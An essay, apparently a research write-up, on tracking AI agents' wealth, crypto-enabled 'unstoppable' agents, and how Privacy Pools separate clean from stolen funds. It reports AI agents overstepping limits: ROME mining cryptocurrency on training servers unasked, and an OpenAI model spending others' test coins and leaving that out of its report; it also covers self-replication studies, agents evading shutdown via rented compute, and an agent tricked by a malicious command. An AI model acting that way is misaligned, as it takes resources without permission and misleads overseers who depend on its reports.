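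A regulator could track this kind of wealth without watching payments, and with hardly any loss of financial privacy, by asking each large fund how much money it lets models allocate without meaningful human review and publishing only the total. The weak point is the word "meaningful", since a fund whose managers approve trades without reading them, like the company director in the first section, could report that humans make all its decisions.

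The slow scenario is therefore easier to reconcile with d/acc than the fast one, at least on privacy. A government can learn that AI controls 40% of pension money without knowing what any person bought, but it needs far more information to find one agent with a hidden balance.

### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They start from four properties of blockchains:

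- Sovereignty: blockchains lack the chokepoint that banks provide.
- Immutability: once the network accepts a payment or a program, nobody can normally reverse or delete it, whereas a bank can often undo a mistaken transfer.
- Pseudonymity: addresses have no names attached.
- Trustless transactions: smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold money, pay a seller automatically once the seller delivers, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other.

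They then derive three kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity. Their example is the agent from the first section that launches a pyramid scheme.

Autonomy is how hard it is to stop the agent or undo what it did. The pyramid scheme is a smart contract, so it could keep taking victims' money after someone had shut down the agent that wrote it. Anonymity is how hard it is to trace the scheme to the agent, or to notice that an AI is involved at all. Automaticity is how easily the agent could get help. If it offered a reward through a smart contract, strangers might do the work because the contract guaranteed payment, without knowing that an AI had hired them. Marino and Juels extend the example to a reward for assassinating politicians.

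Tracking would mainly reduce anonymity. Even if investigators found an agent's Bitcoin and identified the pyramid scheme, they couldn't freeze the coins or delete the scheme. They could warn victims, ask exchanges to refuse the coins and look for the server the agent runs on. These steps all depend on people outside the blockchain who are able and willing to act, so tracking is much less useful without them.

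Marino and Juels also acknowledge that the four properties are not absolute. Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once, some smart contracts include a way to shut them down, and exchanges and stablecoin issuers have some control. Their own proposals often rely on these exceptions. They expect critics to object that the harms are familiar crimes committed by an AI, and they answer that agents can work in very large numbers, make mistakes, and adopt intermediate goals that their operators never chose.

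### Unstoppable agents

The survey by Allen and colleagues, from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group spread across several universities, considers what happens if nobody can switch such an agent off, and calls it an "unstoppable autonomous agent". Somebody might build one on purpose, perhaps maliciously, or an agent that serves customers might escape its intended limits and copy itself. Even one with a harmless purpose could do damage, because training rewards capture developers' intentions imperfectly.

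In the case of the mixer Tornado Cash, American prosecutors relied on the idea that maintaining the service amounted to running a regulated business. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an AI agent funded, deployed and ran a service itself. If no human directs the agent's payments, prosecutors might have nobody to charge under a law aimed at operators.

The survey reports mixed evidence about whether models have the skills to do this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of the tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That figure is already too slow, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months. Pan and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that models could make a working copy of themselves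 on the same machine. Black and colleagues tested copying onto outside servers and found that models could do many of the steps, such as renting a cloud server and writing a program that spreads itself, but could not complete the whole process.

The models in Black and colleagues' tests struggled particularly with identity verification. This supports the case for identity checks, because it suggests that checks when someone rents a computer are a real obstacle for an agent. But both studies tested models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so they don't show that current models would still fail.

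Allen and colleagues say it is a common misconception in the industry that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. They distinguish two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed script, and "execution autonomy" if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy, but whoever runs their servers can usually turn them off. A wallet only lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, and an agent can do the same through an ordinary payment company.

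*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, claims that some agents already hold their own wallets and pay for their own model calls with "no human able to reach in and stop them". It gives the Spore.fun experiment as an example. Such agents run inside sealed hardware on networks that sell computing power to anyone, including programs, without requiring an account.

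The two accounts differ partly over what counts as stopping an agent. Sealed hardware can shut the developer out, but the agent still needs somebody to supply electricity and a model. A single company supplying both can refuse to continue, but if hundreds of strangers rent out machines through a network, the agent can move to another when one refuses. An agent's ability to keep running therefore depends more on whether enough of those networks exist, and whether it can earn enough to use them, than on whether it has a wallet.

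### What AI systems have earned and taken

The clearest report of an AI diverting resources without instructions comes from the developers of ROME, an open model that a team at Alibaba trained to do software work. According to their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), ROME practised by using tools and running code, and the developers rewarded successful attempts. One morning, Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain.

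The developers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the alerts recurred in separate training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed the agent starting the commands. It had used the company's graphics processors for mining, which took computing power away from training and raised costs. Nobody had asked it to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

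This is good evidence that the agent did the mining but weak evidence that it was trying to get rich. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of learning to use tools. They don't say how much it mined, whose wallet would have received the coins, or what the agent might have done with them. ROME may have repeated something from its training data, such as the commands that criminals run on hacked servers. It wasn't an especially strong model, solving about 25% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, so an agent apparently doesn't need to be very capable to divert resources this way.

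A case at OpenAI provides better evidence about motive, because the model wrote down its reasoning. On 26 June 2026, a research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model turned to other people's wallets after failing to get free test coins. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that it found 362 addresses it could open with publicly known recovery phrases, and spent coins from one of them. The model reasoned that the coins were worthless and that their owner had effectively abandoned them. Its final report didn't mention where the coins came from.

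Sepolia coins have no value outside testing, so nobody lost anything. The incident matters because the agent ran short of funds, looked for some, and took them without permission. It was trying to finish a task that people had given it and didn't save the coins for itself, so this isn't an example of accumulation.

OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, three months later, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*. The payment was on a public ledger and the model's reasoning was in OpenAI's records, but apparently nobody had looked, which suggests that visibility is not enough. Engadget reports that the company now monitors all traffic and alerts its security staff if it detects live internet access. OpenAI's new safeguard and the Alibaba firewall both monitor computers, and neither requires monitoring the public's payments.

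Agents that earn money openly have mostly earned little or used other people's capital. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also mention a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, which comes to $168 for a week of continuous work. If the blogging agent had the same costs, it would have had $32 left over. (The figures come from different systems, so this only gives a rough idea of the margin.)

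An AI agent called Terminal of Truths made the most famous large gain. Someone gave it a wallet containing GOAT, a "meme token", meaning a cryptocurrency that people buy largely as a joke. Marino and Juels report that the agent promoted the token and pushed its value above $1 million. The agent might have had trouble spending close to that much, because selling a lot of a small token drives its price down. But the case shows that an AI can turn public attention into money, which is relevant to fears about influence.

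Much larger sums belong to investors. Allen and colleagues describe projects that pool people's money and let AI models decide how to trade it. They report that ElizaOS managed $22.9 million at its peak. They give a peak of $755.4 million for AIXBT, but describe it as a market-intelligence agent, so it is unclear how much of that money an AI was investing. Investors still own the money in these funds and presumably want it back, so it counts as AI wealth only if the AI decides how to use it.

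Agents also lose money. Marino and Juels report that AIXBT sent about $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had given it a malicious command. An agent that anyone can trick this way will have trouble building a fortune, but this limit on their wealth will disappear as agents get better at security.

On 18 November 2026, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said that her state had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She didn't name the banks or the other companies. Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026) says that the reports don't specify what the agents did inside the banks or mention any affected customers. NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents* notes that an investigation doesn't necessarily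 lead to charges.

The Arizona announcement is therefore evidence that a state's chief prosecutor takes the possibility seriously, but not yet that an AI has taken money from a bank. Agents have broken into other organisations' systems this year, and agents may likewise have got into a bank's computers without touching an account.

Public cases probably understate how often agents exceed their instructions. Two days before the Arizona announcement, California sued OpenAI. Infobae reports that the complaint alleges the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but disclosed only 27 incidents. Most of the alleged incidents may have had nothing to do with money, but if companies don't publish everything, outsiders can't conclude much from the small number of known financial cases.

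In the recorded cases so far, one AI agent mined coins without permission, another spent someone else's test coins, and several made or lost money with their operators' knowledge. People fear that an agent will steal money of real value, keep it, and use it to buy its own computing. None of these agents is known to have done all three, but the cases provide evidence about some of the steps.

### Who wants to track what

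Marino and Juels want to track AI agents' accounts and activity. Besides the search for agents' "signatures" mentioned earlier, they call for tools to help wallets and exchanges monitor accounts known to belong to agents. They also recommend testing agents before release for harmful uses of cryptocurrency, limiting how much agents can spend, requiring a human signature on some wallets, and asking for proof of human approval when a payment looks unusual.

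They want these controls to apply only to agents, because other blockchain users would otherwise resist them. But pseudonymity makes it difficult to tell agents from people. For example, an exchange that required a face scan whenever a payment looked odd would end up scanning many people.

Allen and colleagues focus more on finding agents than on measuring their money. They ask how anyone could detect and shut down unstoppable agents when no single party has the authority to do it. They also discuss spending caps, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spends much faster than usual. They favour preventive controls because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and blockchain payments cannot be reversed.

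Others work through institutions. Know-your-agent (KYA) schemes would identify an agent and whoever is responsible for it, while beneficial ownership registries cover companies. Arizona is investigating AI developers. Large American banks have taken the simpler approach of blocking outside AI agents from operating in customers' accounts, according to Reuters reporting republished by NDTV.

A register of AI-held wealth would record how much money each AI system controls. Marino and Juels don't propose one, even though they are among the writers most worried about agents with money. But the accumulation argument seems to require something like it, because an agent may have many accounts, and watchers who looked at them one at a time might see nothing unusual.

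Such a register would need a rule for deciding what counts as one AI. Allen and colleagues cite research in which profit-seeking trading agents learned to collude without any direct way to communicate. Suppose a thousand people each give $1 million to a separate agent running the same model. The register might list a thousand holdings, but if the agents respond to events in the same way, they could affect markets like a single investor with $1 billion. Adding up wealth by model would reveal this concentration, but it would also group together people with no connection to one another.

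A register could also record the wrong agents, because honest operators would fill in the forms but an anonymous developer who had left a program running on rented servers would not. Many registers have this problem, but it matters more here because the unregistered agents are the ones people worry about.

### Is there anything to track yet?

Sceptics can reply that present agents hold very little and depend on people who can switch them off. Much of the evidence for this comes from Qu and colleagues, who describe today's agents as limited by the computing power and tools that a human operator supplies. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects such as 3D modelling and architectural design, in which a leading agent successfully completed only 2.5% of the work. Agents have improved since that 2025 result, but one that failed so often would struggle to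 cover its running costs.

Marino and Juels mention a broader sceptical view that people have exaggerated the dangers of AI error, misuse and misalignment. If better training can make agents reliably do what their operators intend, an agent that holds a large balance is no more worrying than an accountant who does.

The accumulation argument is that tracking should start while the sums are small, so agents' small holdings don't refute it. They do weaken the case for any particular system of surveillance. A government that began screening everyone's payments for AI wealth in 2026 would collect a great deal of information about people and very little about AIs, possibly for years. But monitoring systems take time to build, and governments might need one quickly if agents that earn $200 a week improve as fast as agents have improved at other tasks.

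The disagreement therefore depends on whether people can build defences in the time it takes an agent to go from barely covering its costs to being difficult to stop. Nobody has measured that time. Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark records both what an agent earns and what it spends, so researchers can't say whether agents are getting closer to making a profit. Such a benchmark would be a cheap way to get early warning without looking at anyone's bank account.

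People can switch off almost every agent described above, but they may not choose to. Under the taxed arrangement that Qu and colleagues expect to see early, a developer who receives a fifth of what an agent earns has a good reason to leave it running. If the developer pays tax on that income, the government has a reason to leave it running too.

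## How Privacy Pools separate clean funds from stolen ones

Supporters of d/acc and people who want AI wealth tracked disagree about programs that earn their own money, but neither side wants thieves to benefit from what they steal. A middle position is to let users keep their payments private while proving what regulators most need to know, that the money did not come from a known crime. Privacy Pools, a design that Buterin helped invent, is the best-known attempt to do this. It followed the legal trouble over Tornado Cash, a mixer that hid the payments of thieves and honest users alike.

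### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. Everyone in a pool deposits the same amount, so the amount can't be used to match a withdrawal to a deposit. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024), the withdrawer proves that one of the deposits on the contract's list is theirs, and the contract checks that nobody has already withdrawn it. The proof doesn't reveal which deposit it is.

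A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, and sending it some from the old address would link the two. Users instead rely on relayers, services that submit the withdrawal for a fee (Blockhead, 2023).

On 8 August 2022 Tornado Cash reported that a user of its largest pool could hide among 51,286 deposits. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) disputes such figures. It uses five rules of thumb to match deposits with withdrawals from clues that careless users leave on the public ledger. It also finds that paying people to deposit could attract users who take little care over privacy.

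That same month, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, chiefly because North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. According to a court summary quoted in the forum thread *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy (90 % slash)*, more than 65% of North Korea's "dirty crypto" went through mixers in 2021, up from 21% in 2019. Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering, which means that investigators had not linked the rest to it.

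In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the Treasury. The sanctions office could block property, but the judges held that a smart contract nobody can alter isn't property, because nobody can own it. In a passage that the writer Molly White quotes, they compared the software to a lawyer, whose client may own a right to legal services without owning the lawyer. White noted that the judges didn't discuss validators, who add transactions to Ethereum's ledger. Many blocks already left out payments to sanctioned contracts, so the network had a partial chokepoint.

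The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, as Crypto Valley Journal reports, but the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the developers, continued. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted him of unlicensed money transmitting but failed to agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Prosecutors want to retry him on both charges, even though the Treasury has withdrawn the sanctions he is accused of evading. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027, with his request for an acquittal still pending. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group that supports him, notes that he faces up to five years in prison on the existing conviction whatever happens at the retrial.

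Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes a hearing at which a prosecutor implied that anyone whose money mixed with criminals' money in Tornado Cash might also be liable. Even if no prosecutor brings such a case, an exchange that hears this may refuse any funds from a mixer. Honest users then need a way to show that their coins aren't the stolen ones.

### The design

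The 2023 paper *Blockchain Privacy and Regulatory Compliance* proposed letting users prove that their money came from lawful sources, or that it didn't come from known unlawful ones, without publishing their whole transaction history. Buterin's co-authors included people from both sides of the debate over financial privacy. Blockworks lists Jacob Illum as chief scientist of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, while Ameen Soleimani co-founded a cryptocurrency company. Fabian Schär and Matthias Nadler worked at the University of Basel.

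The design relies on hash functions. A hash function turns any input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the input. With that tool, the system works as follows:

1. **Commitment.** The user's software picks two random numbers, a secret and a nullifier, and hashes them together. The user sends this hash, the commitment, to the contract with the money. Anyone can see the commitment, but nobody can see the numbers behind it.
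2. **Merkle tree.** The contract adds the commitment to its list of deposits. It hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, the root. Changing any entry would change the root. In a tree of 1,024 deposits, a user can prove that one is present with only ten other hashes.
3. **Association set.** Somebody chooses a subset of the deposits and builds a second tree from it. *KZG Privacy Pools* explains that users can choose the subset themselves or take one from a third party, known as an association set provider.
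4. **Proof.** When withdrawing, the user proves that the same deposit belongs to both trees, without revealing its place in either.
5. **Nullifier.** The user also publishes a hash of the nullifier alone. The contract stores it and rejects any later withdrawal with the same hash, so nobody can spend a deposit twice. The commitment hashed the nullifier together with the secret, so observers can't match the two codes.

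An association set can include only approved deposits, or every deposit except suspicious ones. If a pool has 500 deposits and three come from a known hack, a provider can publish a set of the other 497, and anyone who proves that their deposit is in that set also proves that it isn't one of the three. A new deposit stays out of the first kind of set until somebody approves it, but is included in the second kind until somebody objects.

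The company 0xbow runs the main working version, in which users can deposit any amount and withdraw it in parts. The formulas in Privacy Pools' *Circuit Architecture Overview* and the inputs in Privacy Pools' *Circuits Interfaces* show what a withdrawer proves. The withdrawer knows a deposit for which all of the following are true:

$$c = H(v, \ell, H(n, s)), \qquad c \in T_R, \qquad \ell \in T_A$$

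$$h = H(n), \qquad 0 \leq w \leq v, \qquad c' = H(v - w, \ell, H(n', s'))$$

The symbols on the first line describe the deposit and the two trees:

- $H$ is the hash function, and $c$ is the commitment.
- $v$ is the amount the commitment holds, and $\ell$ is a label that identifies the original deposit.
- $n$ is the nullifier and $s$ is the secret.
- $T_R$ is the tree of all commitments, with public root $R$, and $T_A$ is the tree of approved labels, with public root $A$.

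The second line covers spending. The public code $h$ prevents a second withdrawal from the same commitment, and $w$ is the amount withdrawn. Anything left over goes into a new commitment $c'$, with a fresh nullifier $n'$ and secret $s'$. The public sees $R$, $A$, $h$, $w$ and $c'$, while $c$, $v$, $\ell$, $n$ and $s$ stay hidden. The proof also covers the details of the withdrawal, so a relayer can't redirect the money.

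The new commitment keeps the old label. If the provider later removes that label from the approved list, the user can no longer withdraw the remainder privately, even though the first withdrawal went through.

### Ten deposits, one stolen

In what economists call a separating equilibrium, two kinds of people, each acting in their own interest, behave differently and so reveal which kind they are. For example, a firm that makes reliable washing machines can cheaply offer a ten-year guarantee, but a firm that makes bad ones can't afford to. Buterin and his co-authors claim that Privacy Pools can separate honest users from dishonest ones in a similar way. In a passage that Blockhead quotes, they write that users with "good" assets have "strong incentives and the ability" to prove that they belong to a good-only set. A thief would also want to prove this but can't.

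Suppose ten people each make a 1 ETH deposit, labeled D1 to D10. D10 comes from a hacked wallet, and everybody knows this because deposits are public. Each person later withdraws 1 ETH to a new address.

In an ordinary mixer, each withdrawal could belong to any of the ten depositors, so the anonymity set is ten and each withdrawal has a 10% chance of being the stolen one. Now a provider publishes a set containing D1 to D9, and the nine honest users prove membership:

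| Withdrawal | What the withdrawer proves | What an observer learns | Anonymity set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine honest ones | The deposit is one of D1 to D9 | The money isn't from the hack, but any of nine depositors could have withdrawn it | 9 |
| The thief's | The deposit is one of D1 to D10 | The money is from D10, because the other nine withdrawals account for D1 to D9 | 1 |

Each honest user's withdrawal could have come from any of nine deposits instead of ten, and the user is free of suspicion. The thief's withdrawal can now be linked to the stolen deposit, although nobody broke any cryptography and the thief revealed nothing.

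The result doesn't need the honest users to coordinate. If $k$ of them have proved that their money is clean, the chance that any remaining withdrawal is the stolen one is:

$$\frac{1}{10 - k}$$

Suppose one of ten users holds stolen funds. Before anyone proves their funds are clean, each user has a 10% chance of being that person. For each user who hasn't given proof, the chance rises to 20% after five others have, 50% after eight, and 100% after nine. Each proof makes the remaining users look more suspicious, so those who didn't care at first have a growing reason to provide one too.

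Privacy Pools only work if users who prove their funds are clean are treated differently from users who don't. If exchanges and shops accepted unproven money, honest users would have little reason to provide a proof, and the thief could hide among those who hadn't. The set must also be large enough to protect privacy. A user who proves membership in a set of two shows that their money is clean, but also reveals that they are one of two people.

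Timing also affects the size of the anonymity set. In describing a similar prototype, developers at Stellar, another blockchain, point out that a withdrawer can hide only among earlier deposits. Someone who withdraws right after the fourth deposit has an anonymity set of four, even if more people deposit later.

Using an unusual set can also expose a user. Suppose a cautious provider drops D9 as well, because its owner once bought from a suspicious seller. Eight people prove membership in the stricter set, D1 to D8. If one withdrawal instead carries a proof for D1 to D9, observers can guess that it came from D9. The owner loses their privacy despite having committed no crime and having a valid proof.

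### Should anyone have to prove innocence?

Some privacy advocates reject this arrangement. The roadmap that opened the 2025 discussion *Ethereum Privacy* says Ethereum must provide privacy "unconditionally, without forcing users to prove their innocence". It argues that private transactions should be the norm on the network and that a system treating privacy as suspicious is badly designed.

The ten-deposit example gives this view some support. Suppose one honest user refuses on principle to prove anything, while the other eight honest users comply. Observers now see two unproven withdrawals, the refuser's and the thief's, so the refuser has a 50% chance of being taken for the thief. The same conduct in an ordinary mixer would have carried a 10% chance, so refusing makes an honest user look much more suspicious even though the proof is voluntary.

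Soleimani replies in *Ethereum Privacy* that private money differs from encryption because it depends on other people. A person can encrypt a diary alone and get the full benefit, but a private payment needs other users to hide among, so it matters who they are and how many there are. He concludes that if private transactions become the default with no way to dissociate, honest users will have to give cover to hackers and terrorists to get any privacy themselves. He sees the tool for dissociating as an extra choice, which he thinks makes users more sovereign.

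Another participant, who compared private payments to cash, accepted that dissociation is powerful but objected that it gives outside authorities a role. The participant suggested leaving the option to systems built on top of Ethereum.

Soleimani is right that users produce anonymity together, so the comparison with encryption fails. His claim that the proofs are voluntary is weaker, because once most people provide them, refusing puts a person at a disadvantage. He also concedes that financial institutions could still demand a customer's full transaction history on top of the proof. How much pressure people feel will depend on what exchanges ask for, so cryptography can't settle the argument.

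Ethereum itself is still some way from making privacy the default. In a Berlin talk, *GETTING SERIOUS ABOUT ETHEREUM PRIVACY*, Buterin (2025) advised waiting until people have verified the cryptography much more thoroughly, since a flaw could let someone create unlimited money undetected. He also complained that existing tools are awkward, as a private payment took him about five clicks and a 30-second wait in a separate wallet with its own recovery phrase.

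### Viewing keys

An older compromise is the viewing key, which lets someone read a user's private transactions without being able to spend the money. Soleimani says Zcash and Tornado Cash both let users reveal transactions in this way. Before co-writing the Privacy Pools paper, Nadler and Schär proposed a rule based on this kind of disclosure, under which anonymous payment systems would be legal but users would have to show their history to a financial authority. Authorities could then account for the money of everyone who had complied and treat the rest as probably criminal.

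The rule would also separate good money from bad, but Soleimani points out that it would create a "honeypot", a government store of transaction histories that someone could leak or abuse. A December 2024 breach at Coinbase, the American exchange, shows the risk. In a filing reproduced by White, Coinbase blames insiders, says 69,461 customers were affected, and dates the discovery to May 2025. An association set proof needs no such store because the user publishes only the proof and keeps the history.

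A viewing key can reveal information that an association set proof can't. A judge suspected of taking bribes could give an auditor the viewing key to her wallet, and the auditor would see who had paid her. Proof that her money came from a clean set wouldn't help, since a briber's money may be lawful until it is used for the bribe.

But a viewing key reveals only what the user chooses to reveal. In *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy*, a critic argues that authorities will never be satisfied with such keys, because a user could reveal a few legitimate transactions and hide many others. The judge could hand over the key to one wallet and take the bribe in another, and that key wouldn't show the auditor whether she had other wallets.

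People who can reveal their transactions can also be forced to. Buterin warned in Berlin that anyone who links a private transaction to a person can imprison or torture them until they give up the secret behind it. That secret may expose their entire history. Privacy Pools users hold such secrets too, so a proof that reveals little protects them better from an exchange that wants to know more about them than from police who use violence.

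### What 0xbow built

0xbow launched its version on Ethereum in 2025. The Block's *0xbow unveils 'Privacy Pools,' a new blockchain privacy tool* names Soleimani among the people who introduced it. In the paper's scheme, according to arhat's *Privacy Pools*, the user specifies an association set when withdrawing, but in 0xbow's version the company is the only provider of these sets, and the contract accepts only its latest list.

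According to L2BEAT's independent assessment, *Privacy Pools*, 0xbow screens the depositing address and usually approves the deposit within hours. A deposit without approval can leave only by "ragequit", in which the original depositor publicly withdraws the money to the address it came from. In the ten-deposit example, the thief would get 1 ETH back at an address already publicly linked to the hack. 0xbow can't confiscate the money or return it to the victim.

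The system hides only the link between a deposit and a withdrawal. Depositors, recipients, amounts and times stay public. Letting users deposit and withdraw any amount is convenient but risky. If someone deposits 1.37 ETH and a new address later withdraws 1.37 ETH, the matching amounts may reveal the link.

In 2026 L2BEAT counted 7,830 deposits on Ethereum worth about $29.8 million in total, of which $9.4 million was still in the pools. Each currency has its own pool, and the ether pool had received 6,220 of the deposits. Six of the fourteen pools had received fewer than ten deposits each. One had received only one, so a proof that a withdrawal came from an approved deposit in that pool does not hide which deposit it was.

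The number of deposits also overstates the number of people. In an earlier count, Envio's *Privacy in Public* found 2,320 distinct depositors in the ether pool. Envio, which sells tools for reading blockchain data, then looked for withdrawals made between one minute and two hours after a deposit of the same size. About 11% of withdrawals from the ether pool matched, as did 37.5% in two tiny pools. Some of these matches will be coincidences. Envio suggests that experienced users could also create false matches to confuse observers, but the data can't show that anyone has.

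Envio found that 91% of withdrawals went through relayers, which saves users from paying the fee from an address that might identify them. Two relayers handled almost 98% of that traffic on Ethereum. In 2023, Blockhead complained that relayers are centralised services and that Privacy Pools wouldn't change this, which has been true so far. A relayer can't see which deposit funded a withdrawal, but a user refused by both would have to find another relayer or risk being identified by paying the fee themselves.

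The number of deposits 0xbow has rejected is harder to determine. Envio counted 440 ragequits against 5,180 deposits across four blockchains, and describes them as the compliance system working as intended. But a depositor can ragequit at any time, approved or not, so some of the 440 may have come from depositors who changed their minds. The ragequit rate ranged from 6% in the main ether pool to 78% in a small pool on another blockchain.

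Private withdrawals depend on the list of approved deposits, which failed in two ways on 11 March 2026. 0xbow's system published a root that no deposit belonged to, which stopped every private withdrawal for two hours. The list also lost all its approved deposits in fxUSD, a dollar-linked token, for 13 days, and during that time their owners could get their money out only by ragequitting in public. L2BEAT records no loss of funds in either case.

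Railgun, a comparable system, is far larger than 0xbow's Ethereum pools. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) counts 122,477 Railgun deposits worth about $5.06 billion by 12 May 2026, roughly 170 times the value of all deposits in those pools. Railgun checks each depositor against blocklists, and blocked money can't move inside the pool. Users can also trade and lend privately there, which gives them a reason to keep their money in the pool.

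Size doesn't guarantee privacy, though. *The Anonymity Gap* (2026) examined the full history of Railgun and of five pools run by Hinkal, a similar system. For each transaction, it ruled out earlier deposits that could not have led to it. This shrank the average anonymity set by 40% to 59% on Railgun and by 49% to 57% on Hinkal, compared with a baseline based on timing. Someone who expected to hide among 1,000 depositors might be hiding among only 400 to 600.

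### The power to write the list

0xbow has much less power over its users than a bank does. It doesn't learn which deposit funded which withdrawal, and it can't freeze money already in the pools, since users can always withdraw it through ragequit. L2BEAT warns that any two of four keyholders could change the contract that handles new deposits and relayed withdrawals. They could use a malicious change to steal money passing through the contract, but not money already in the pools.

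However, 0xbow has a lot of power over users' privacy. It could publish a list containing only one user's deposit, and if that user withdrew, anyone could tell the withdrawal was theirs. Users wouldn't see this on the website, because it takes the size of the anonymity set from 0xbow's own feed. They can check the published list before withdrawing, but most people won't.

Removing an approved deposit can also expose a payment the user has already made. Suppose a woman deposits 10 ETH, privately withdraws 3 ETH to pay a clinic, and leaves 7 ETH in the pool. If 0xbow then drops her deposit from the list, she can recover the 7 ETH only by ragequitting, unless 0xbow puts her deposit back. L2BEAT notes that ragequitting reveals the earlier withdrawal.

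A d/acc supporter might fairly object that the design restores a central authority. The Fifth Circuit ruled that nobody owned or controlled Tornado Cash's unalterable contracts. But 0xbow vets depositors and decides who may withdraw privately, so a government could ask the company to exclude someone.

Several competing providers would reduce this power. *Privacy Pools*, by IPTF, an Ethereum group concerned with privacy for institutions, lists flexibility as a strength because each jurisdiction could define its own sets. Providers might admit only low-risk deposits, exclude only high-risk ones, or require identity checks or proof of personhood. The critic in *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy* considers this flexibility a weakness because American, Russian, Chinese and European lists would differ, and one country may see a theft as patriotic when another sees it as a crime.

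Both descriptions are accurate, and the effect on users depends on the government. A journalist paid by a newspaper that her government has banned would be on the clean list abroad but not at home. She could use a foreign list, but local exchanges might not accept it. Each additional list also splits users into smaller crowds, as the owner of D9 discovered. A single list would hide everyone best, but it would also give the most power to whoever maintains it.

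"Clean" refers only to where money came from, so an AI agent that earned its money lawfully would belong on any of these lists, no matter who or what decides how to spend it.

### Stolen money that nobody has noticed yet

A provider can only exclude thefts that it knows about. The critic in *Dangers of Ethereum Privacy* points out that an address may look clean for months or years before somebody links it to a crime. If the hacker behind D10 deposits on Monday, gets approval that afternoon and withdraws on Tuesday, a victim who notices the theft on Wednesday is too late, because the withdrawal already carries a valid proof.

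How often this happens depends on the kind of crime. When hackers empty an exchange, the exchange usually notices quickly, and anyone can follow the coins on the public ledger until they reach a pool. Victims of investment fraud may take a year to realise they have been defrauded. Money from bribery or tax evasion may never appear on a list, since neither party wants to report it. OpenAI took three months to notice that its research model had spent someone else's test coins. A provider that approves deposits within hours would probably have cleared those coins, although owners of real money tend to check their balances more often.

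0xbow's contract reduces the problem by checking the latest list of approved deposits at each withdrawal. If a hacker's deposit loses its approval, the hacker can no longer privately withdraw whatever is still in the pool. A longer wait before approval would catch more thefts, but it would also delay every honest user, and a month-long wait would drive away people who need their money sooner.

IPTF notes that honest users can also produce a new proof later, against an updated set. Suppose that a month after everyone in the ten-deposit example has withdrawn, investigators discover that D4 was stolen as well. Each of the nine people who had proved that their money was clean now has a one-in-nine chance of being the second thief. The eight honest ones can prove membership in a new set that leaves out D4 and D10. If they all do, the only one of the nine withdrawals without a new proof must be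 D4's.

This requires eight people to keep their secrets safe, hear about the discovery and respond. If three of them don't, four withdrawals remain under suspicion, three of them made by innocent people. By then the thief may have spent the money, and whoever accepted it relied on a proof that was valid at the time. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a stricter variant, in which the withdrawer proves that the money hasn't passed through a sanctioned address within a set period. That helps with money that changes hands before it reaches the pool, but it also depends on someone having sanctioned the right address. *zkMixer* (2025) notes that a one-time proof about a single deposit has limits, because money that has already been through a pool can return as a new deposit.

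## Whether transaction monitoring and registries would find an AI's wealth

Privacy Pools would let through a program that sells honest work, so to find that program's savings a government would need broader measures, such as screening everyone's payments and keeping registers of who owns companies and who runs AI agents. Supporters and opponents of such surveillance often assume it would work. Banks have screened payments for crime for decades, which provides evidence on whether it would.

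### How much crime monitoring finds

In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized or froze probably about 0.2% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system, or roughly $3 billion. Seizures are recorded, though patchily, but nobody can observe the total laundered. The UN researchers estimated it from older studies of drug sales and other crimes, and gave a range of 2.1% to 4% of world GDP.

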